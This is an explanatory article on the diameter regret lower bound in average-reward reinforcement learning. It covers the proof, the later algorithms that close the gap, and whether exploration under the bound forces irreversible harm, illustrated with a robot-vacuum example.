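# The diameter regret lower bound and irreversible harm from exploration

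## What is the bound, and why might it seem to imply harm?

The diameter regret lower bound is a theorem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, such as a program that plays a game or a robot that cleans a floor. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved that every learning method loses some reward in some unfamiliar environments. In the worst case, the loss grows with the environment's diameter, roughly the travel time between the two situations furthest apart. An agent learning a game by trial and error loses points, but the consequences can be much more serious on a road or in an operating theatre. This raises the question of whether the theorem implies that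 learning agents must cause irreversible harm.

### A vacuum cleaner in an unfamiliar flat

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts work in a flat it has no map of. To keep the arithmetic short, the robot can only be in the hall, in the living room, or stuck under the sofa. From the hall, it can drive into the living room in one step. In the living room, it can sweep the open floor, which earns a reward of 0.5 and keeps it in the room, or drive back to the hall, which takes one step and earns nothing. It can also sweep under the sofa, which earns nothing in this flat and gets it stuck half the time. Once stuck, it can try to wriggle free, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of returning it to the hall.

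This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the robot's chance of wriggling free is one in ten on every attempt, no matter how many have failed. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. "Enter the living room, sweep the open floor, wriggle if stuck" is a policy, and no other policy earns more in this flat in the long run. Its average reward, the reward per step over an endless run, is 0.5 from any starting place, because the share of time spent reaching the living room approaches zero as the run gets longer. The best achievable average reward is usually written $\rho^*$.

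The robot starts without any of these numbers. In the setting of Jaksch and colleagues, the learner has only the lists of states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. On its first day, the robot can't rule out that the dust under the sofa is worth 1 a step, twice as much as the open floor, and in a flat with a taller sofa that might be true. It can find out only by trying. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn what it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) similarly describes it as taking actions that look less than ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment.

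Regret measures what this learning costs. Fix a horizon $T$, the number of steps over which to judge the agent. The regret is the reward an optimal policy would have collected over those $T$ steps minus the reward the agent did collect. Jaksch and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$. The term $T\rho^*$ stands in for the optimal total; in expectation the two differ by an amount of the order of the diameter at most, however long the run. Suppose the robot starts in the living room with a horizon of 1,000 steps, so that the optimal policy collects 500. Suppose also that it sweeps under the sofa once, gets stuck, and never tries again. On average it then earns nothing for twelve steps: one for the sweep, ten for the wriggling and one for the drive back from the hall. It finishes with about 494, and its regret is 6.

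Every step counts in this sum, including the early ones. Much other work in reinforcement learning judges only the policy that comes out at the end of training, whereas here the agent has no free practice period. The optimal policy also makes its own run through the flat from the same starting point, so the robot earns no credit for doing its best in a bad position that it got itself into. (Other definitions of regret are more lenient on this point.)

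How regret grows with the horizon $T$ matters more than its size at any one horizon. Regret is sublinear if the loss per step goes to zero as $T$ grows, and linear if the agent keeps losing a fixed share of the reward forever. A robot that gets stuck once and learns from it has a regret of 6 whether it runs for a thousand steps or a million, so its loss per step falls from 0.006 to 0.000006. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, compare the learner with an agent that knows everything in advance, and point out that the learner converges to optimal play exactly when its regret is sublinear.

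### The diameter

The diameter $D$ of an MDP is the largest, over all pairs of states, of the expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other. In symbols,

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

The inner minimum picks the quickest policy $\pi$ for a given trip, and the outer maximum then picks the slowest trip. The three-state flat has six trips. An event with one chance in ten per attempt takes ten attempts on average, and an event with one chance in two takes two, which gives these expected times:

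| From | To the hall | To the living room | To being stuck under the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | – | 1 | 3 |
| Living room | 1 | – | 2 |
| Stuck under the sofa | 10 | 11 | – |

The largest entry is 11, so that is the flat's diameter. Because the diameter is an expected time, it need not be a whole number. For example, Jaksch and colleagues draw an MDP with a diameter of 3/2. It has four states with two actions in each, where one action leads to a fixed neighbour and the other leads to either of the two remaining states with equal probability.

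The diameter depends only on the layout of the environment and the odds of each move, not on rewards. The table includes the trip to the underside of the sofa, even though no sensible policy would go there on purpose, and it would be the same if the robot earned its reward in the hall. The number of states and actions sets a minimum for the diameter, since an agent with few actions needs several steps to reach many states, but it sets no maximum. If the chance of wriggling free falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the diameter rises to 101. At one in a thousand, it is 1,001. At zero, the robot never gets out and the diameter is infinite.

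### Environments with no way back

An MDP with finite diameter is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The flat is communicating as long as the robot has any chance of getting free. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the term to Bather (1973) and a looser version, the weakly communicating MDP, to Platzman (1977). In the looser version, one group of states is mutually reachable and closed, meaning that no action leads out of it. The agent eventually leaves any states outside the group for good, whatever its policy.

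A new robot vacuum cleaner in its box is in a passing state of that kind, because once its owner puts it in the hall, nothing the robot does will return it to the box. If the model includes the box as a fourth state, the diameter becomes infinite, although the robot's prospects have not changed. Designers accidentally create infinite diameters by including states that the agent cannot reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture of the game, but no player who starts from a solid wall can produce it. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that when a model contains unreachable states, the diameter is unbounded and their bounds "become vacuous".

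The widest class is that of multichain MDPs, in which some states may be impossible to reach from others. Every MDP meets the formal definition of the term, so *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses "multichain" and "general" interchangeably. Communicating MDPs are a subset of weakly communicating MDPs, which are a subset of multichain MDPs. Yu and Heidt (2026) explain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that an agent in a communicating or weakly communicating environment can always recover from a poor decision, but outside those two classes it may commit itself permanently to a worse long-run regime. Their example is a machine that descends a slope too steep for it to climb again.

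A trap is a state, or set of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which its long-run reward is lower than it could have been. If the robot has no chance of getting out from under the sofa, the space there is a trap. The robot earns nothing per step instead of 0.5, so its regret grows linearly, by 0.5 at every step, without end. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap by this effect, as a state where any agent that reaches it incurs at least linear regret.

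An action is irreversible if no policy can reach some earlier state again after it. An action can have several possible outcomes, so AI planning researchers define reversibility over all of them. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action strongly reversible from a state if one policy leads back there from every outcome and never leaves the agent stranded on the way. It calls an action irreversible if, in each of the states under consideration, no policy has even a possible route back from every outcome. If a robot stuck under the sofa has a one in ten chance of escaping each time it wriggles, sweeping there is strongly reversible, because the robot can keep wriggling until it escapes and then drive back in. If it has no chance of escaping, the same sweep is irreversible, even though the robot gets stuck only half the time.

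An irreversible action need not lead into a trap. The robot cannot undo leaving the box, but it loses nothing by leaving. Some other irreversible actions do cause a loss. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the everyday example of a robot arm that pushes the object it is working on out of its own reach.

### From lost reward to lasting damage

The theorem is a worst-case lower bound on regret. For every learning algorithm, and for all sufficiently large numbers of states $S$, actions $A$, diameter $D$ and horizon $T$, there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which the algorithm's expected regret after $T$ steps is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Other things equal, quadrupling the diameter doubles this bound. Quadrupling the horizon also doubles it, so the bound on regret per step halves.

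The bound can seem to imply that an agent that keeps learning after deployment must eventually do irreversible damage if its world has many places that are hard or impossible to leave. No algorithm can learn without some regret, and this regret grows with the diameter. In the flat, the diameter grew as it became harder to get out from under the sofa, and a sofa with a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape seems almost the same as a sofa with none.

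The bound may seem to imply harm partly because of how Jaksch and colleagues explain why a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound. They observe that trying an inferior action can land the learner in a "bad part" of the MDP, and that returning to a "good part" may then take as many as $D$ steps. In the earlier conference version of the paper, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner write that "the learner may suffer regret D for such exploration". These words describe a loss measured in steps, but a reader can easily picture a surgical robot or a self-driving car in the bad part.

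Writers on AI safety have raised much the same concern without referring to the theorem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that badly chosen actions may destroy an agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. Common exploration methods, which either act at random or treat untried actions as promising, do nothing to avoid this. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues briefly that exploring requires non-optimal acts, that some non-optimal acts would have disastrous consequences, and that nobody wants a system to try those even once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) connects the concern most closely to regret theory. It argues that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours, and that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Yu and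 Heidt add that essentially any real-world system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem, so states with no way back occur in practice.

The dark conclusion needs three claims to hold together:

- Some loss is unavoidable. Whatever the learning algorithm, there are environments in which it collects less than an optimal policy would.
- The loss must fall on irreversible actions. The agent cannot pay for what it learns entirely with mistakes that it can later undo.
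- The loss is harm. When the agent collects less reward than it could have, people or things they value suffer damage.

The theorem bounds total regret, so it bears directly on the claim that some loss is unavoidable. The total alone doesn't determine whether the loss must come from irreversible actions, because that depends on where in the environment the regret builds up. The robot loses 6 units over twelve steps without reward whether or not the sofa has a way out. Whether the loss is harm depends on what the rewards stand for. Harm means damage to people or to things they value, whether or not the reward function records it, and the reward function in the flat records swept floor.

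## What does the lower bound prove, and how?

### The exact statement

Theorem 5 of Jaksch and colleagues begins with any learning algorithm, any numbers of states and actions $S, A \ge 10$, any diameter $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and any horizon $T \ge DSA$. For every such choice there is an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ in which, from any starting state, the algorithm's expected regret after $T$ steps is at least

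$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

No MDP has a diameter below $\log_A S - 3$. The condition on $D$ requires a diameter well above this minimum to leave room for the tree of states in the proof. The condition on $T$ ensures that the agent has at least $D$ steps for each state-action pair.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that beats the bound in every MDP of the given size and diameter. The MDP is chosen after the algorithm and its run length are fixed, so it can be tailored to both. If the MDP were fixed first, the claim would be false. For any single MDP, there is an algorithm that starts with the best policy and never changes it, and its expected regret there stays below $D$ however long it runs. The same algorithm may do terribly in another MDP.

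The theorem's bound does not hold for every MDP with diameter $D$. If every action in every state earns the same reward, the regret is zero no matter how far apart the states are. The opponent also chooses the environment based on $T$, so the bad environment for a run of 4,000 steps differs from the one for a run of a million. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a single environment in which an agent's regret keeps growing like $\sqrt{T}$.

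### An environment with one slightly better action

The proof adapts an older argument about multi-armed bandits. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, like a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, where each action ("arm") plays one machine. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) explains why some loss is unavoidable even in a bandit. After $T$ plays, at least one of the $A$ arms has been played no more than $T/A$ times, and $n$ plays are only enough to estimate a payout rate to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose every arm pays out half the time, except for one whose rate is higher by $\sqrt{A/T}$. The agent can't reliably identify that arm, and losing $\sqrt{A/T}$ on each of $T$ plays adds up to $\sqrt{AT}$. The exact version of their result multiplies this by 1/24.

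Bandit problems have no distances between states, so Jaksch and colleagues use two states to bring in the diameter. The candidate actions earn 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_1$. The proof does not depend on what the zero reward represents. From $s_1$, each candidate action returns the agent to $s_0$ with probability $\delta$. From $s_0$, each candidate action moves the agent to $s_1$ with the same probability $\delta$, except for one good action that does so with probability $\delta + \varepsilon$. They set $\delta = 4/D$, so the agent typically spends $D/4$ steps in one state before switching.

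An agent that ignores the good action spends half its time in each state and averages 1/2 per step. An agent that always takes the good action in $s_0$ gets back to $s_1$ slightly sooner, and its average reward is

$$\frac{\delta+\varepsilon}{2\delta+\varepsilon}.$$

The full environment contains $k = \lfloor S/2 \rfloor$ copies of this pair, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each copy has $A' = \lfloor (A-1)/2 \rfloor$ candidate actions, and only one copy contains a good one. The remaining actions join the $s_0$ states into a tree so that the agent can travel between copies. One action leads towards the root and $A'$ lead away from it. These moves always succeed and earn no reward.

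The agent therefore has to find one good action among $kA'$ candidates, roughly $SA/4$ of them. The longest trip leads from the $s_1$ state at the end of one branch to the $s_1$ state at the end of another. The agent has to wait until it drops out of the first, climb to the root, descend the other branch and wait again to get in. This takes at most $2(D/4 + \lceil \log_{A'} k \rceil)$ steps on average, which stays within $D$. The diameter is finite, and whether such an environment can contain an action that nobody can undo is a separate question. (For diameters under 12, $\delta$ would exceed 1/3, and Jaksch and colleagues use a different construction, with a bandit problem in each state.)

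### How many trials reveal the good action?

In each trial, the agent takes a candidate action in $s_0$ and sees whether the switch happens. After $n$ trials of an ordinary action, the agent has seen about $n\delta$ switches, and this count typically varies by about $\sqrt{n\delta}$ by chance. The good action adds $n\varepsilon$ switches. The agent can detect this difference only when $n\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{n\delta}$, which requires about $\delta/\varepsilon^2$ trials. With $kA'$ candidates to check, the agent needs about $kA'\delta/\varepsilon^2$ trials in total.

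Each wrong choice in $s_0$ lowers the chance of reaching $s_1$ by $\varepsilon$. A visit to $s_1$ lasts $1/\delta$ steps on average and gives a reward of 1 per step instead of the usual 1/2, so it yields about $1/(2\delta)$ more reward than an average stretch of the same length. A wrong choice therefore reduces the expected reward by about $\varepsilon/(2\delta)$.

The opponent who builds the environment now has to choose $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is large, the agent finds the good action early and stops losing reward. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the agent never finds the good action but hardly misses it. The opponent does best in between, where the search would take about as long as the whole run. Setting $kA'\delta/\varepsilon^2$ equal to $T$ gives

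$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{\delta k A'}{T}}.$$

The agent spends about half of its $T$ steps in $s_0$ and loses about $\varepsilon/(2\delta)$ on each of them. The total is

$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2\delta} \approx \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{kA'T}{\delta}},$$

and because $1/\delta$ is $D/4$ and $kA'$ is about $SA/4$, this grows like $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Jaksch and colleagues give essentially this sketch in the conference version of their paper.

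The sketch also shows why the bound contains the square root of the diameter. Suppose the diameter is four times larger, so that $\delta$ is four times smaller. Each visit to $s_1$ then lasts four times as long, and a given difference in probability changes the reward four times as much. But switches are rarer, so their number fluctuates less, and the largest $\varepsilon$ that the agent will still miss is half as big, so the loss doubles rather than quadruples.

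The full proof has to rule out cleverer ways of searching. It first merges all the $s_0$ states into one, which lets the agent try candidates from any copy without travelling between copies. This can only help the agent, so its loss in the tree must be at least as large as its loss in the merged version.

The next step compares the environment with a decoy in which no action is better than the rest. In the decoy, the agent's trials in $s_0$ have to spread over $kA'$ candidates, so the average candidate gets about $T/(2kA')$ of them. Jaksch and colleagues then adapt a lemma from the theory of bandits. If the agent would take a certain action $n$ times on average in the decoy, then making that action better by $\varepsilon$ raises the average by at most

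$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\delta}}\cdot\sqrt{2n}.$$

An agent can react only to what it observes. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the two environments produce nearly the same observations, so the agent behaves nearly the same way in both.

Finally, Jaksch and colleagues place the good action at random among the candidates and compute the average regret over all placements. At least one placement must have regret at least as high as the average, which proves that the MDP in the theorem exists. To make the inequalities work, they set $\varepsilon$ to one fifth of the value in the sketch.

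### A run of 4,000 steps

Take $S = A = 10$, $D = 40$ and $T = 4{,}000$, which just meets the condition $T \ge DSA$. The tree has five copies of the two-state pair, one at the root and four on branches, each with four candidate actions. The longest trip takes about 22 steps on average: ten to leave one $s_1$ state, two to pass through the root and ten to enter another $s_1$ state.

The switching probability $\delta$ is 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0045. An agent that knows the good action averages 0.511 per step, against 0.5 for an agent that doesn't. Over 4,000 steps, an agent that never finds the good action earns about 44 less reward.

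The agent has about 2,000 steps in $s_0$, enough for 100 trials of each of the 20 candidates. In 100 trials, an ordinary action switches 10 times on average and the good action 10.4 times, but either count typically varies by about 3 by chance. The agent would need about 5,000 trials to see the difference for a single candidate, which is more than the whole run allows, and about 100,000 to check all 20.

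An agent can still get lucky or shift its trials towards actions that look promising. With these numbers, the lemma implies that any agent takes the good action at most about 500 times, averaged over the possible placements. Its expected reward is at most about 2,027, while the benchmark $T\rho^*$ is 2,044, so it loses at least 16. The proof rounds some terms down to reach a simple formula, which gives a lower bound of about 13.

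In this example, the stated bound of $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ is 60, but the formula in the last line of the written proof gives only about 13, because it has $D/4$, $\lfloor S/2 \rfloor$ and $\lfloor (A-1)/2 \rfloor$ under the root in place of $D$, $S$ and $A$. The written proof therefore supports at most a quarter of the published constant, although the order of growth is the same.

A constant as large as the published one does hold for larger problems and longer runs. In *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) arrange the copies in a binary tree. The agent then needs only three actions for travelling, one to the parent and one to each child. This leaves $A - 3$ actions as candidates for the good action, instead of about half, which makes it harder to find.

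Shihab and colleagues prove constants between 0.0152 and 0.0291, depending on the conditions. For example, 0.0200 holds with at least 40 states, at least 10 actions, a horizon of at least $25DSA$ and a diameter of at least $8(\ell + 1)$, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest path through the tree. All the constants require at least 24 states, but the general theorem also covers the example with ten states, where it guarantees a worst-case regret of about 60 among environments with a diameter of at most 40.

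### UCRL2 and optimism

A lower bound would be of little interest if every known algorithm did far worse. Jaksch and colleagues therefore also analyse an algorithm of their own, called UCRL2, and prove an upper bound on its regret. UCRL2 follows a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, and it works in episodes:

1. It estimates the reward and the transition probabilities of each action in each state from what it has seen so far.
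2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true value with high probability. All MDPs within these margins count as plausible.
3. It finds the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal in it.
4. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then it starts a new episode.

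Under UCRL2, the robot vacuum cleaner from the earlier example would go under the sofa, because the dust there might give a reward of 1 per step. If it does, the robot gets a high reward. If not, the robot collects data that lower its estimate, and it eventually stops planning to go there. Either way, the optimism helps in the long run, as long as the robot can get out again.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-p$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

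$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/p)}$$

for every starting state and every horizon above 1. Here $p$ is the failure probability, the chance that the guarantee does not hold. (They write $\delta$ for it, although it has nothing to do with the switching probability in the lower bound.) UCRL2 needs to know the numbers of states and actions beforehand, but not the diameter.

The diameter enters this bound because it limits how much better one state can be than another. From any state, the agent can reach the best one in at most $D$ steps on average, and it misses at most one unit of reward per step. If the agent misjudges where an action leads, it therefore loses at most about $D$ times the error in its estimated probabilities. These errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, and summing them over all states and actions gives a factor of $\sqrt{SAT}$. Estimating the probabilities of $S$ possible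 next states contributes another factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

In the example with ten states, this guarantee is very weak. With a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a maximum regret of about 9 million after 4,000 steps, although no agent can have a regret above 4,000 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound falls below the trivial limit of $T$ only when $T$ reaches about $5 \times 10^{10}$ steps. This probably reflects the conservative constants in the analysis more than the behaviour of UCRL2, which may learn much sooner.

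Even without constants and logarithms, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, which is 20 in the example. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of $D$ and $S$, and that better algorithms or better proofs would close the gap.

### How later work closed the gap

Much of the later progress came from replacing the diameter with a quantity that takes rewards into account. The bias of a state is the total reward an optimal agent gains or loses in the long run by starting there, and the bias span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. In the flat with the sofa, a robot that starts stuck needs eleven steps on average to get back to work and misses 0.5 in reward on each, so the bias span is 5.5, while the diameter is 11. The span never exceeds the diameter and can be far smaller. It can also be finite when the diameter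 is infinite, as when a robot starts in a box it cannot return to.

Bartlett and Tewari introduced this idea in 2009 with an algorithm called REGAL. Their paper also stated a lower bound on regret proportional to the one-way diameter, the longest expected trip to the most favourable state, and not just to its square root. If this bound were correct, long distances would increase regret much more than the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues implies, and no algorithm could keep regret growing with only the square root of the bias span.

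Osband and Van Roy showed that the published argument does not prove the REGAL bound. Standard techniques give only a bound that scales with the square root of the one-way diameter. They suspected that the REGAL argument counts the same loss twice. A bad choice can lead to a long run of steps without reward, and this loss can be counted either all at once when the choice is made or step by step as it happens. The sketched proof counts the full loss at every step, although the shortfall in a single step is never more than about 1. They proposed treating the REGAL bound as a conjecture that is probably false, and conjectured instead that some algorithm attains $\sqrt{DSAT}$ regret up to logarithmic factors.

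Three years later, Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, proved an upper bound of this form. Their algorithm, EBF, estimates differences in bias between pairs of states and uses them to narrow down the plausible MDPs. For sufficiently long runs, its regret is at most $491\sqrt{DSAT}$ times the square root of a logarithmic factor, even if it isn't given the diameter. If it is given an upper limit $H$ on the bias span, $H$ replaces $D$ in the bound. But EBF has to solve an optimisation problem for which Zhang and Ji found no efficient method, so their result shows that the bound can be achieved in principle but doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

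In the same year, *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) announced the rate $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for a simpler algorithm that needs no prior knowledge. The status of this result is less clear, because *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) leaves it out of its comparison of earlier methods and describes EBF as the only one that had reached the optimal rate.

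Boone and Zhang then gave a polynomial-time algorithm, PMEVI-DT, that attains the optimal rate in terms of the bias span without prior information about the span. They also state a matching lower bound. For any limit $H$ on the bias span, every algorithm has an environment within that limit where its regret grows like $\sqrt{HSAT}$.

| Algorithm | Year | Regret bound without constants and logarithms | Efficient method known? |
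|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | 2010 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | Yes |
| EBF | 2019 | $\sqrt{DSAT}$, or $\sqrt{HSAT}$ with a known limit $H$ on the bias span | No |
| PMEVI-DT | 2024 | $\sqrt{HSAT}$, where $H$ is the bias span and need not be known | Yes |

So the gap has closed in rate, up to logarithmic factors. Much of it may remain on runs of realistic length, because the guarantee for PMEVI-DT has a second term that grows like $T^{0.45}$ and carries higher powers of $S$ and $A$. Ignoring logarithms, the ratio of the main term to this second term only doubles when the horizon becomes a million times longer.

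Replacing diameter with bias span also narrows what the lower bound means. The agent is forced to lose reward because some states are worth more than others and it doesn't know which actions lead to the better ones. Distance alone doesn't force this loss. If distant states are equally good places to start from, the bias span is zero, and the agent loses only what it would lose in a set of ordinary bandit problems.

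### Regret in one fixed environment

The bounds so far concern the worst environment for a given horizon. One can also hold the environment fixed and let the horizon grow. In the ten-state example, $\varepsilon$ would then stay at 0.0045, so an agent that kept going for many millions of steps would eventually identify the good action and lose very little from then on.

Jaksch and colleagues proved that in any fixed MDP with finite diameter, the expected regret of UCRL2 grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Between a thousand steps and a million, $\log T$ doubles, while $\sqrt{T}$ grows about 32-fold. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the factor in front of the logarithm depends on how similar the best and second-best policies are. In the proof sketch, finding the good action takes about $kA'\delta/\varepsilon^2$ trials, and each adds about $\varepsilon/(2\delta)$ to the regret,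 for a total of about $kA'/(2\varepsilon)$. If an opponent makes $\varepsilon$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, this total grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

Nobody knew the smallest possible factor for communicating MDPs in general until 2025, when Boone and Maillard found a lower bound for it. Their bound applies to consistent learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ in every environment of a given class. This excludes an algorithm that is perfect in one environment only because it always takes the actions that are optimal there. They show that a consistent learner's regret in an MDP $M$ is at least $K(M)\log T$, apart from terms that grow more slowly than $\log T$, where $K(M)$ measures how hard $M$ is to learn.

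They explain the idea with an environment of ten states arranged in two circles. The inner circle gives an average reward of 2 per step and the outer circle gives 1, with random noise in both. A learner soon notices that the inner circle seems better. But in a second environment, the inner circle is the same and the outer circle gives an average of 2.1. A learner that stays on the inner circle can't tell which environment it is in, and in the second it would miss the higher reward. To be consistent in both, it has to keep returning to the outer circle, even in the first environment, where every trip loses reward.

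Boone and Maillard call an environment like the second one a confusing model. It agrees with the true MDP wherever an optimal policy spends its time in the long run, yet the two have no optimal policy in common. The constant $K(M)$ is the lowest price at which a learner can rule out all confusing models. In symbols,

$$K(M) = \inf_{\mu} \sum_x \mu(x)\,\Delta^*(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_x \mu(x)\, I_x(M, M^\dagger) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every confusing } M^\dagger .$$

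Here $x$ ranges over all state-action pairs, and $\mu(x)$ is the number of times the learner tries $x$, in multiples of $\log T$. The gap $\Delta^*(x)$ is the reward lost in one such try compared with optimal play, and $I_x$ measures how much information one try provides for telling $M$ from $M^\dagger$. $I_x$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The learner must also enter each state as often as it leaves it, because the visits have to form a possible route.

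This last requirement distinguishes general MDPs from bandits, where an agent can try any arm at any time. Another difference is what Boone and Maillard call co-exploration. Under mild conditions, a consistent learner must try every action that is part of optimal long-run play more often than any multiple of $\log T$. For example, if two circles give equal reward, the learner can't use only one of them. Visits to the other add no regret in themselves, but the learner needs the information they provide.

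*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches the bound, with regret of $K(M)\log T$ plus terms that grow more slowly. Under mild conditions on the class of environments, $K(M)$ therefore exactly determines how much regret an agent must incur to learn a given environment over a long enough run. But Boone also shows that $K(M)$ can jump when the environment changes only slightly, so an agent can't simply compute it from its current estimates. Boone and Maillard prove that calculating it is computationally hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the environment.

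The 2025 results are more specific than the worst-case theorem about where the regret comes from. Over a long run in a fixed environment, almost all of a well-designed learner's regret comes from trying actions that it has good reason to think are inferior, to make sure that they are. It tries them less and less often, but never stops if there are confusing models that it can rule out only in this way. Like the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues, these results assume a finite diameter, so the learner can still get back to any earlier state after each such trial.

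## Does the bound force any action that cannot be undone?

The theorem of Jaksch and colleagues does not force any irreversible action, because its setting has none. It assumes a finite diameter, so the agent can always return to any earlier state, however slowly.

The environment in the proof is milder still. Each candidate action in $s_0$ either leaves the agent there or moves it to the better state $s_1$, so a wrong choice never worsens its position and only lengthens the average wait from $1/(\delta+\varepsilon)$ steps to $1/\delta$. Since $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta/20$, the wait grows by at most 5%. In the example with a diameter of 40 and 4,000 steps, the average wait is 10 steps with an ordinary action and about 9.6 with the good one. The lower bound comes from adding up many small delays like this one. The proof does not involve the "bad part" of the MDP that Jaksch and colleagues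 mention when they explain why the diameter matters.

### When the diameter is large compared with the run

The guaranteed loss is also small compared with the length of the run. The theorem requires $T \ge DSA$, so $DSAT$ is at most $T^2$, and

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT} \le 0.015\,T .$$

The theorem requires $T \ge DSA$, so the bound never exceeds 1.5% of $T$, the most reward any agent could collect. Since $S$ and $A$ are both at least 10, the same condition keeps the diameter at or below $T/100$, which means the agent can recover from any state within 1% of the run, on average.

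The condition on $T$ limits the diameters the theorem covers, so the formula's growth with $\sqrt{D}$ does not imply that the loss goes to infinity with the diameter. With ten states, ten actions and 4,000 steps, the theorem covers diameters only up to 40. It covers a diameter of 1,000 only for runs of at least 100,000 steps, and for an infinite diameter no run is long enough. The formula could not hold for every diameter in the 4,000-step example, because at a diameter of about 178,000 it would give a loss of 4,000, which is all the reward there is. The upper bound for UCRL2 is infinite when the diameter is infinite, so neither bound guarantees anything in that case.

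In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) cover part of the range that the older theorem leaves out. They prove that on runs of up to $DSA/32$ steps, every algorithm has expected regret of at least $T/4$ in some MDP with a diameter of at most $D$. Their environment contains a tree of states that give no reward. To earn any reward, the agent must find the one action, at one leaf, that can take it to a state with a reward of 1 per step. Each attempt at that action succeeds only with probability $2/D$.

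With ten states, ten actions and a diameter limit of 4,000, the door can be in any of 45 places, and each attempt at the right place has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. An agent that spreads 4,000 steps evenly across those places tries the right one fewer than 90 times, so its chance of getting through is less than 1 in 20.

Losing a quarter of the reward is much worse than losing 1.5%, but the agent does not make its position worse, because it starts with nothing and fails to find something better. It can return to the root of the tree in one step from the good state and from every leaf. The diameter is large only because the good state is hard to enter. A state that is hard to enter raises the diameter as much as one that is hard to leave.

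### Infinite diameter without irreversible actions

The same ambiguity remains when the diameter is infinite. Fruit and colleagues discuss a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The usual model lists all 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them cannot be reached from any permitted start. These unreachable states make the diameter infinite, although the taxi cannot do anything irreversible.

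UCRL2 never settles on a good policy when its model includes these impossible states, because it keeps trying to reach them. It assumes that any state it has never visited has the highest possible reward and a small chance of being reached from any other state. In simulations of the taxi problem by Fruit and colleagues, its regret grew linearly. When they removed the 100 impossible states from the model, it learned normally.

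Their own algorithm, TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning), more readily rules out reaching unvisited states. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$, and the action has never led to a new state, TUCRL assigns zero probability to it ever doing so. With ten states and ten actions, the threshold after a million steps is 100 tries. Because the threshold rises with time, the algorithm occasionally allows for new transitions from each action again, in case it has missed a rare one.

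Fruit and colleagues prove that TUCRL's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the full model has infinite diameter. The only diameter in their bound is that of the part the agent can reach. In the taxi simulations, TUCRL learned with the impossible states included, although the researchers shrank the margins of error for these runs to 1% of the size the theory prescribes.

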